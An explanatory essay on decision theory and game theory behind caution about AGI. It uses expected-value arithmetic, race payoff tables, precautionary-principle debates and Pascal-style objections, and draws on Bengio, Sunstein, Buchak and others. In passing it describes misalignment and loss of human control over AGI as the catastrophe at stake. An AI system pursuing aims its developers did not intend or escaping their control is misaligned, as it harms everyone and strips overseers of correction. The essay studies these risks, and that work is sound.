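# Caution under unlikely and unknown catastrophes, and the case against a race to AGI

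## The two arguments and the concepts they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Several companies are trying to build one, and AI researchers disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm so large that its victims recover only over generations or never. Human extinction is the extreme case. Two linked arguments for restraint have come out of this disagreement. The caution argument is about how to act on a danger that may well not exist. The race argument is about why competing developers who all see the danger may still build AGI faster and less carefully than any of them would like.

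Both arguments bear on choices such as whether a developer should release its next AI system now or spend another year on safety work when a rival is a few months behind. The developer's engineers think the system will probably be safe, but they put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if it is released now. Most of that risk comes from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The engineers think the extra year would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent.

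The caution argument has four premises.

1. A catastrophe from AGI would be vast and irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Estimates of that probability may miss hazards.
4. Caution costs less than it saves.

If all four hold, the developer should hold back even while believing that things will probably go well. The race argument adds three more.

5. Being first to build AGI is valuable.
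6. Safety work takes time.
7. A catastrophe would fall on everyone, whoever caused it.

According to the race argument, rivals cut safety below the level each would choose alone. This is in slight tension with the caution argument, which is advice for someone who controls what happens next, because the race argument is a reason to doubt that any single developer has that control.

### Expected value and the case for caution

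Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues for caution in two long essays replying to sceptics. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he argues that anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, because nobody yet knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend. He measures a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss it would cause, so even an improbable event can deserve attention if the loss is great enough.

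This is reasoning by expected value: the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of two players who each decide when to deploy AGI, has a compact version for the player who goes first. Write q for the chance that the first AGI built causes a catastrophe, W for the gain from building a safe AGI first, and D for the loss to everyone from a catastrophe. Leaving aside the cost of the investment, going first is worth

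(1 − q)W − qD.

Suppose, with invented figures, that W is 2 and D is 10. If q is 10 per cent now, immediate release has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. If q falls to 1 per cent in a year, release then has an expected value of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88. A developer with no rival gains by waiting unless the delay itself reduces the value by more than 1.08, even though immediate release has a positive expected value and a 90 per cent chance of going well.

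One worry about such sums is that a large enough D will justify anything. Pascal argued for belief in God in roughly this way, since an infinite loss outweighs any finite one at any probability above zero. Bengio replies that the case for caution doesn't depend on an infinite loss or a tiny probability. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. The strength of his reply depends on how reliable that estimate is, and Bengio himself does not think polls of experts are enough to settle policy.

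His earlier essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from 2023, has a way for readers to build up a figure of their own from four smaller judgements. How likely is it that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (p1)? If they do, how likely is it that someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal (p2), or will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (p3)? And how likely is it that existing defences would then hold (p4)? The chance of catastrophe is approximately

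p1 × [1 − (1 − p2)(1 − p3)] × (1 − p4).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of the two things goes wrong, if they are independent. Someone who answers one half to the first three questions and 80 per cent to the last gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5 per cent. Without p1, the chance that anyone can build the thing at all, the figure is 15 per cent, which is closer to q. If the same person trusted the defences at 99 per cent, the 7.5 per cent would fall below 0.4 per cent. Two people who agree on the first three questions can therefore differ by a factor of twenty because they place different trust in defences designed for human attackers.

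The person making the estimate may also want it to be low. In his open letter to AI researchers in *Transformer* (2026), Bengio admits that for years he fell into motivated reasoning, telling himself that catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find the fixes in time. This is one person's account, but developers with money and careers at stake have at least as much reason to think this way as he had.

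The fourth premise is the easiest to take for granted. Bengio grants that slower development could mean finding a cure for cancer somewhat later, and he thinks the delay is worth it. He also considers a harder objection, that fear of extinction could lead governments to build a surveillance state in the name of safety. He answers that protecting democracy is part of reducing the danger, since authoritarian governments lack the checks that catch bad decisions. That may be right, but it defends only the kind of caution he favours. If another kind of caution carries its own chance of catastrophe, that chance must be included in the same calculation, so the premise needs a separate argument for each measure.

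### Risk, deep uncertainty and unknown unknowns

These calculations assume that someone knows q. Decision theorists reserve the word "risk" for cases like this, in which the decision-maker knows both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, the decision-maker can list the outcomes but has no well-founded probabilities for them. Misalignment in AGI seems to be such a case, because people can describe how it might happen but have no record of past AGIs from which to estimate how often it does. An unknown unknown is a possible outcome that the decision-maker has not thought of and so has not assigned a probability.

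What can the developer do if its 10 per cent is soft? It can try a range of values. With W at 2 and D at 10, releasing now beats never releasing at any q below one in six, so an honest range of 2 to 30 per cent falls on both sides of the line. It can also drop probabilities and use maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That gives no help here, because catastrophe is the worst outcome whether release comes now or in a year. With an unknown unknown there is nothing to enter in the sum at all. An estimate that engineers build up hazard by hazard leaves out whatever is missing from their list, which is a reason to think the true q higher than the stated one, by an amount nobody can give. (The year of waiting may hold surprises of its own.)

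Bengio's 2023 essay usefully distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, it is sensible to work on the details rather than dismiss the scenario. Bengio responds to the complaint that nobody can write rules for a machine that does not exist by arguing that the international regime for biological agents applies whatever the exact pathogen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a related point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reason not to treat strangeness as evidence of safety, though it gives no reason to treat it as evidence of danger.

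Waiting also has option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. A developer that waits can still release its system next year, but it may not get to reconsider after releasing a dangerous one. Bengio thinks this kind of uncertainty, together with the stakes, leads to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proven a harm. But the developer keeps its option only as long as nobody else releases first.

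### What a rival changes

Even a developer without rivals may take too much risk. It keeps the profit from success but shares the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else, so D for the developer can be much smaller than D for the world. Bengio calls this an externality and compares it with the climate damage caused by fossil-fuel companies.

Rivalry adds a separate pressure to release, even on a developer that counts the whole of D. L is the loss when a rival builds AGI first, set here at 1. If the rival is certain to release at a q of 10 per cent when the developer waits, waiting is worth −0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −1.9, while releasing now is worth 0.8. The danger is the same either way, so the difference comes only from the first-mover advantage, which is what the first to build AGI gains over the second. A developer that would have waited without a rival therefore releases.

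The rival's choice is uncertain, and the rival is making the same calculation. In such cases, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the situation and its payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

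| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same holds for B, so each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with racing as defection. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and a promise to hold back does little unless it can be enforced.

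Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the payoffs are wrong and change them in three steps. They lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear crises more likely. They lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival can steal or sabotage the leader's work, so a lead may not bring lasting dominance. They raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers together.

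| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, which gives it 5 rather than 3. If B races, A still does best by racing, which gives it 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one third.

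The third step would change the game even without the other two revisions, because its payoff of 5 for mutual restraint exceeds even the original 4 for racing alone. But the 5 represents what cooperation would be worth, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely states are to achieve it. An advocate of racing who doubts that any agreement would hold has little reason to accept the number.

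Changing the size of the catastrophe can also turn one game into the other. In the example of the developer and its rival, W is still 2 and L is still 1. If either releases now, q is 10 per cent, and if both wait, it is 1 per cent. Each has an even chance of being first when they move together. The developer's expected values are then as follows.

| | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.40 | 0.30 |
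| Developer releases now, rival waits | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Both release now | −0.55 | −1.55 |
| Developer waits, rival releases now | −1.90 | −2.90 |

At a D of 10, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20, the top two rows change places and the game becomes a stag hunt. The rivals' beliefs about the danger therefore partly determine which game they are in. If one believes D is 10 and the other believes it is 20, only the second might wait. Even at a D of 20, a developer should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 73 per cent likely to wait too.

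Companies often say they would slow down if they could, but Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "they can" and that the race results from their own choices. He has a point if the race is a stag hunt, because companies that trusted one another would have no reason to race. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, a company that slowed down alone would lose. Companies could still act together, though, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then begun work on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* (2026).

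### How every side could lose

Rendall and colleagues apply the race argument to the United States and China and find three dangers: a country may lose the race, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. They expect a race to blur the balance of power and encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, so that a government might strike rather than let a rival pull decisively ahead. They add that leaders who regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. Their main claim about loss of control is that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race therefore favours whoever skips the safety work. It also encourages secrecy and makes joint research harder.

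The danger of losing the race differs from the dangers of war and loss of control because a government that fears being overtaken may well decide to go faster. The claim that all sides could lose therefore has to rest on the other two dangers. Bengio suspects that leaders will give loss of control too little weight because it seems speculative to them, while the fear of a rival's supremacy is rooted in centuries of armed conflict.

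Some people draw the opposite lesson from the same danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 writings on superintelligence urged the United States to compete hard, argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan depends on China not attacking while the lead grows, and on the US government actually using the lead this way. The lead must also be large enough, since being a few months ahead does not give a developer time for a year of safety work.

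Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race between the United States and China has begun. They think China does not yet talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, though it might start if it came to believe that the United States was racing. The strength of the race argument therefore depends partly on what rivals are doing and what they believe about each other. Establishing those facts requires different evidence from deciding how to act on a small probability.

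| Premise or conclusion | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe would be vast and irreversible | Philosophical argument about the value of what people would lose; the record of past disasters and recoveries |
| Its probability is not negligible | Surveys and forecasts; the behaviour of current AI systems |
| Estimates may miss hazards | The record of past surprises; reasoning about unseen events |
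| Caution costs less than it saves | Economic models of delay |
| Being first is valuable | Economic models; the history of earlier technologies |
| Safety work takes time | Developers' own schedules and delays |
| A catastrophe would fall on everyone | Technical analysis; expert judgement |
| Rivals cut safety below what each would choose alone | Game-theoretic models; experiments with people; the conduct of developers and governments |

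## Philosophical arguments: when an unlikely catastrophe justifies caution

### The break-even probability

Take a single developer with no rivals, which must either build AGI or never build it, and count never building as worth zero. Building has a positive expected value only if

(1 − q)W > qD.

Adding qW to both sides gives W > q(W + D), so building is worthwhile only while q is below

q* = W/(W + D).

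This break-even probability depends only on how many times worse a catastrophe would be than success would be good. If the catastrophe would be 9 times as bad, q* is 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as bad, q* is 1 per cent. (The one-in-six line in the earlier example, with W at 2 and D at 10, comes from the same formula.)

Two people can therefore agree that q is 5 per cent and still disagree about whether to build AGI, because one thinks the ratio is 9 and the other 99. They may disagree partly about who counts. Someone who cares only about people now alive may choose a fairly low ratio, since AGI might save many of them from disease. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and anyone who regards that as a loss has a larger D. But a good AGI might benefit later generations too, which raises W, so counting more people does not necessarily raise the ratio.

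A developer that can build later may have a reason to wait even when q is below q*, as in that example. Lowering q raises the expected value of building by the reduction multiplied by W + D. A much smaller danger is enough to justify a delay than to justify giving up AGI.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the same idea as a rule of safety that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed other risks. Price thinks the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss a danger that leading AI researchers took seriously. He puts the heavier burden of proof on whoever wants to set the danger aside, because missing a real catastrophe is far worse than raising a false alarm. Emergency rooms likewise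 accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts put the burden on the accuser because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to how low the threshold should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He treats that as the highest risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. But a q* of one in 10 million implies that catastrophe would be about 10 million times as bad as success would be good, and people who expect AGI to cure major diseases are unlikely to accept that ratio. Airlines also make some 36 million flights a year, so each flight needs to be safer than it would if there were only one. Price's rule is more convincing as a reason to study a danger than as a reason to give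 up AGI. Studying a danger requires much less sacrifice, so a probability far below q* can justify it.

He also gives an example of how widely risk estimates can differ within one organisation. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. If q* lay between those figures, a launch would be justified under the managers' figure but not under the engineers'.

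### The precautionary principle and the charge of paralysis

Some philosophers and regulators would rather not rest such a decision on a number that nobody can measure. The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Principle 15 says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AGI, it would stop a government from rejecting an inexpensive safety test because nobody had proved that misalignment would occur, though the government could still reject the test for other reasons.

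The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) explains in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that uncertainty is no reason to avoid precautions under the weak form of the precautionary principle, but is a reason to take them under the strong form. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, a declaration by environmental advocates and scholars, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Under that rule, an AGI developer would have to show that its system was safe before building it.

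Critics call the weak form trivial, arguing that no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. This criticism may be too hasty in the case of AI. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". The weak form is at least an answer to anyone who treats that as a reason to do nothing.

The strong form faces a more serious objection. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that it gives no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between. Applied to AGI, it forbids release, which might cause a catastrophe. It also forbids a ban, because people might die of diseases that AGI would have cured, and enforcement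 might require the surveillance state that Bengio considers.

Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form partly because it requires firms to research the risks of their products. Drug regulation already works roughly like this. The US Food and Drug Administration requires extensive testing before it approves a drug and puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). This does not paralyse the regulator, because a company can meet the burden by running a trial on a limited number of people. There is no equivalent trial for AGI, because a system that escaped its developer's control would not harm only volunteers. Until someone devises a convincing test, requiring proof of safety amounts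 to a ban, which again raises Sunstein's question about the harms of a ban.

The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, replies that precaution has to take all the dangers into account, including those of inaction. Someone who stays at home forever to avoid traffic is not being cautious, because inactivity has its own dangers. This is sensible, but it requires comparing the risks on both sides, which the strong form seemed to avoid. Read accepts that some balancing is necessary but denies that it has to be a calculation. He thinks people make most such decisions through practical judgement and ethical values. Two people who judge AGI differently would then have little basis for settling their disagreement.

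### Maximin and Rawls's conditions

Stephen Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who works on climate ethics, avoids the paralysis by limiting when the principle applies. His core version uses maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from Gardiner's later work that shows the rule's appeal. Option A will either give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, maximin picks B, because B's worst outcome is better than A's. But if you knew that A would almost certainly pay $100 and that B would almost certainly get you slapped, you might well prefer A. Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under three conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls.

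The first condition is deep uncertainty, in which the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities. AGI comes close to meeting it, and the legal scholar Daniel Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. But he also thinks complete ignorance is rare. People can often defend a range of probabilities without being able to say where in it the truth lies. He calls this bounded uncertainty.

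The developer may need only a range for q. Suppose it is between 1 and 5 per cent. If a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as success would be good, q* is 10 per cent. Every value in the range is below that, so maximin would forbid a gamble that looks favourable on every estimate. If a catastrophe would be 199 times as bad, q* is 0.5 per cent. Every value in the range is then above q*, and the developer should refuse to build even without maximin. The rule makes a useful difference only when q* falls inside the range.

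Rawls's second condition is that the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees. Gardiner thinks climate change can meet this condition, because stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 per cent of world output, which is small compared with a possible catastrophe. AGI fits much less well, because its supporters expect enormous benefits. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

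How much people care about further gains also depends on what they already have. The philosopher Christian Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, imagines a society in which everyone can expect to live to 300 and a risky technology might extend that to 400 or 500. Hardly any extra risk seems worth taking in that case. More seems worth taking if life expectancy is 30 and the technology might raise it to 50. Similarly, a healthy person in a rich country may be content to do without AGI, while someone dying of cancer may not be. If caution only postpones AGI, though, people lose only some years of its benefits, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

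The third condition is that the rejected option could have an outcome that people can hardly accept. Extinction plainly qualifies, though Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. But rejecting AGI helps only if the alternative is better. Daniel Steel's account of Gardiner's view, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), includes the requirement that the precaution must be sure to prevent the catastrophe. A sole developer that never builds AGI prevents a catastrophe from AGI, but the world still faces pandemics and nuclear war, which AGI might have made less likely. If the developer has rivals, its restraint may not even prevent the AGI catastrophe.

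The doubtful second condition is the main obstacle to using maximin here. For such cases, Sunstein suggests comparing the sizes of the possible gains and losses, even without probabilities. Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10, and another from −6 to 15. Someone using maximin would pick the first. That is unreasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, but sensible if it is a matter of life and death. The comparison gives little guidance on AGI, because the possible gain and loss are both huge. Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* (2020) calls extraordinary gains "miracles" and suggests that they may be a mirror image of worst cases. He has no settled rule for choices where both a miracle and a disaster are possible and neither has a known probability. He warns at the start of his 2024 essay that its conclusion may read as a "mildly desperate" request for help.

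### Proportionate precautions

Steel thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When caution requires little sacrifice and is sure to work, and the alternative might be catastrophic, many rules lead to caution, so such cases give little help with harder choices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and uses examples from navigation to argue that precautionary practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

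In Steel's own version, anyone applying the principle has to specify how much evidence is needed, how serious the harm must be and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency rules out a precaution if the rule that supports it would also count against it. Efficiency favours the least costly of the precautions that remain.

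The rule "if an activity could possibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, ban it" supports a ban on AGI. But the powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban could possibly lead to a permanent dictatorship, so the same rule also counts against the ban. A rule with a higher standard of evidence may avoid this contradiction. It might require independent tests before release whenever experts can describe a plausible route to catastrophe and current systems show some of the behaviour involved. This rule is consistent because nobody has comparable evidence that the tests themselves would cause a catastrophe. If two kinds of test protect people equally well, the cheaper one is preferable.

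This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis because the rule no longer treats every imaginable harm alike. But much now depends on who sets the standard of evidence. Someone who opposes regulation could set it just above whatever evidence exists about AGI.

Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, sees a similar problem and concludes that the principle will probably give little help with AI. Experts disagree so much that it is hard to say whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger the principle. Even if it is, someone still has to compare the benefits and dangers. This is a fair complaint about a rule with a fixed trigger, but expert disagreement isn't a reason to ignore the danger. If half the experts put q at 10 per cent and half put it at zero, a decision-maker who trusts both groups equally should use about 5 per cent.

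AEI objects to the kind of regulation that the principle has produced. It argues that frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act suit older systems that analyse large data sets but are poorly suited to generative models such as ChatGPT. It would rather regulate specific applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, because regulators can learn from the first mistakes and correct them. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct mistakes.

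Buchak takes a different approach, which keeps the comparison of benefits and dangers but gives more weight to bad outcomes. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, a 90 per cent chance of success has a weight of 0.9. A cautious person might square the probability and give success a weight of 0.81, leaving 0.19 for catastrophe. With that weighting, the developer should build only if

(1 − q)²W > [1 − (1 − q)²]D.

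When catastrophe is 9 times as bad as success is good, its break-even probability falls from 10 per cent to about 5.1 per cent. When it is 99 times as bad, the break-even probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. These figures come from squaring the probability of success, which is only one possible weighting. Cubing it would cut the original break-even probabilities to roughly a third. Unlike maximin, these weightings still allow large enough gains to justify the risk.

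People can reasonably differ about how cautious to be with their own lives. Buchak argues that when a choice affects others whose attitudes to risk are unknown, the decision-maker should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy and future generations. It seems to apply at least as well to AGI, since a developer would be risking the lives of billions of people without asking them. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of caution supports the precautionary principle better than pessimism about unknown probabilities does. But applying this caution still requires some estimate of q, so it cannot replace maximin for someone who thinks no estimate is defensible.

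### Ruin, and whether AGI is one gamble or many

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a very strong form of the principle for a narrow class of dangers. They call these dangers ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the game. A harm counts as ruin only if it is irreversible and spreads through a whole system, as extinction would. For local harms, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

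Their first argument is about taking the same risk repeatedly. If each exposure has an independent chance p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Someone who takes a 1 per cent risk of ruin 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of being ruined (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With the one-in-ten-thousand risk that Taleb and colleagues mention, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures. They argue that if the first risk seems reasonable, the next one will too, so people should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

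Repeating a gamble usually makes it safer. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails with a guaranteed $4. People may reasonably disagree about which to take if they choose only once. Over a long series, almost everyone should take the flips, because they will average close to $5 each. But averaging works only while the gambler can keep playing, so it doesn't protect against a loss that ruins them.

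Whether building AGI is one gamble or many depends on where the danger comes from. If every developer uses the same safety method and the only uncertainty is whether it works, building 100 AGIs is no more dangerous than building one, because the first shows whether the method works. If each new system instead carries its own independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe across 100 systems is 63 per cent. Developers may also learn as they go. If each system were half as risky as the last, starting at 1 per cent, the total risk would stay under 2 per cent however many they built.

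The real situation probably has elements of all three. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and each keeps replacing its models with more capable ones, which looks like many gambles. But the first AGI might help people defend against later ones, or let its owner stop anyone else from building one. Since q covers only the first AGI, a low q does not mean that later ones will be safe.

A single 1 per cent risk may still be acceptable. A patient who will die without an operation may sensibly accept a 1 per cent chance of dying during it, and would be wrong to treat that chance as a certainty. If ruin would also cut off the gains from later AGIs, an expected-value calculation can include those lost gains in D. The argument from repetition is best read as a warning against judging each system separately when we know that many more will follow.

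Taleb and colleagues' second argument is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any finite gain, however unlikely the ruin is. In the formula, q* shrinks towards zero as D grows. But if giving up AGI also carries some chance of extinction, both options have an infinite expected loss, and comparing those losses gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for 3 billion years. That record may exempt ordinary activities from the principle, but neither AGI nor a worldwide ban on it has a similar record.

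The paper applied its argument to genetically modified crops and called for severe limits on them. Ten years later, Sunstein wrote that such crops and nuclear power looked "badly out of date" as examples for this kind of reasoning. Taleb and colleagues can reply with their view that past safety is no evidence against ruin. They are right that ten years without a disaster are weak evidence against a risk of one in ten thousand a year. But if no amount of experience can count against the argument, a harmless technology can stay banned indefinitely.

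### Pascal's wager and tiny probabilities

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that someone unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. The believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and gives up only some worldly pleasures if not. Because the possible gain is infinite, the strength of the evidence for God hardly matters. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish the conduct that others reward. Every choice could then lead to infinite reward or infinite punishment, so the calculation can't show which choice is best.

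A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging raises a similar problem without infinities. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give you a quadrillion extra days of happy life. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected value of his offer is then 1,000 happy days, which is surely more than your wallet is worth. If you still hesitate, he can promise more. Philosophers call the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than a modest certainty "fanaticism".

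Fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. Suppose you would always give up a hundredth of your current chance of winning a prize to make the prize ten times as good. Each trade seems reasonable, but after about 2,750 of them your chance of winning is one in a trillion. To avoid this, you have to refuse a trade that looks just like the last one you accepted, or deny that the prizes can keep getting ten times better. You could also ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but small risks can add up. If a million people each took an independent one-in-a-million risk of destroying the world, and everyone ignored risks that small, the total risk would be about 63 per cent.

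The case for caution about AGI runs into this problem only if q is tiny. If q is 1 per cent, refusing to build makes sense once a catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as success would be good. If q is one in a trillion, the catastrophe would have to be about a trillion times as bad. People take a 1 per cent risk seriously even when the stakes aren't astronomical. Homeowners insure against fires that strike well under 1 per cent of homes in a year, and few people would board a plane that had a 1 per cent chance of crashing.

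Evidence is also more useful for estimating a probability of around 1 per cent than a minuscule one. Researchers can study AI systems and argue about whether q is closer to 1 or 3 per cent, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, though the stakes needed to justify caution are a thousand times larger at the second probability.

When the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion, equally far-fetched possibilities on the other side also matter. Giving up AGI might somehow doom humanity, just as handing over the wallet might somehow cost you a quadrillion happy days. When both chances are this small and speculative, there is no good reason to think that one outweighs the other. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from AGI is much harder to cancel out. An opponent of restraint would need evidence that restraint carries a comparable risk, and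 any such evidence should be counted.

Munthe has challenged people who worry about human extinction to say where they would stop insuring against it, or else explain why they don't attend mass as Pascal advised. In reply, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued that the likelihoods of extinction scenarios are better supported than those of particular religious teachings. Munthe answers that any cut-off for weak evidence is arbitrary. He also finds it odd to dismiss hell as too uncertain while insisting that extinction matters despite the uncertainty.

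This is a good objection to anyone who says that every possible route to extinction demands action, but it has little force against someone who believes q is at least 1 per cent and gives D a finite value. That person needs no cut-off, because a one-in-a-trillion danger adds only a trillionth of D to the expected loss. Probabilities in between are less clear. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a lot of safety work but not obviously an end to AGI development. The reply to Munthe therefore works only if the evidence supports a q of around 1 per cent or more.

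### How much precaution is enough

Munthe's larger worry is that precaution against extinction has no natural stopping point. A little more study might still prevent the worst possible harm, however much people have already spent on studying the danger. He compares such a risk to a black hole that draws in every resource people have. There are also several such risks, and people cannot devote all their resources to each of them.

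If D is finite, the expected-value calculation does limit how much precaution is justified. In the earlier example, cutting q from 10 per cent to 1 per cent was worth 1.08. Another tenfold cut, to 0.1 per cent, is worth 0.108, and the next is worth only 0.0108. If each cut costs 0.1, the developer should pay for the first two and stop. The money saved could go to other work that Munthe says should not be abandoned, such as addressing the lack of clean drinking water and the spread of antibiotic resistance.

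Munthe looks for a limit that does not depend on such a sum. He first proposes identifying an option that is good enough. Suppose there are ten options, from using a technology immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth is good enough, choosing any of the first five is irresponsible, and the extra cost of the last four becomes hard to justify. But it is difficult to say what counts as good enough. If the standard depends on the stakes, the threat of extinction will push it towards requiring us to spend everything. Munthe therefore wants an absolute standard, but he does not yet have one.

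Munthe's second proposal, which he finds slightly more promising, is to decide in advance when the precautions will end. People are reluctant to start expensive projects with vague goals, and once they start, they tend to find reasons to carry on. Setting end points beforehand helps with both problems. Munthe accepts that the exact points will be somewhat arbitrary.

A developer planning a year of safety work could follow this advice by writing down beforehand which test results would lead it to release the system, do more work or abandon the system. A deadline alone would not be enough, because the developer might discover a danger during the year that nobody had thought to test for. It would then need a way to revise the plan without letting every new worry postpone the release.

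## Economic models: what waiting costs and what it buys

Testing a system before release is worthwhile only if the results might change the decision. Economists have modeled what this information is worth and what people lose while waiting for it. Most of these models leave out rivals and calculate how long one careful decision-maker should wait.

### Waiting to learn

In the earlier example, a year of safety work made the developer's system less dangerous. Suppose instead that the developer spends the year testing and only learns how dangerous the system is. It puts q at 10 per cent because it thinks 2 per cent and 18 per cent are equally likely, and the testing will show which is right. W is 2 and D is 10, so the break-even probability q* is about 16.7 per cent. Waiting reduces W to 1.9, because some of the benefits arrive too late.

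Releasing now is worth 0.8, as before. If the developer waits and finds that q is 2 per cent, release is worth 0.98 × 1.9 − 0.02 × 10 = 1.66. If q turns out to be 18 per cent, release would be worth −0.24, so the developer gives up the project and gets zero. The average of 1.66 and zero is 0.83, so waiting is slightly better than releasing now. If the developer learned nothing during the year, it would face the same 10 per cent risk for a smaller benefit, and waiting would be worth 0.71. The difference between 0.83 and 0.71 is 0.12, which is the option value of being able to change course.

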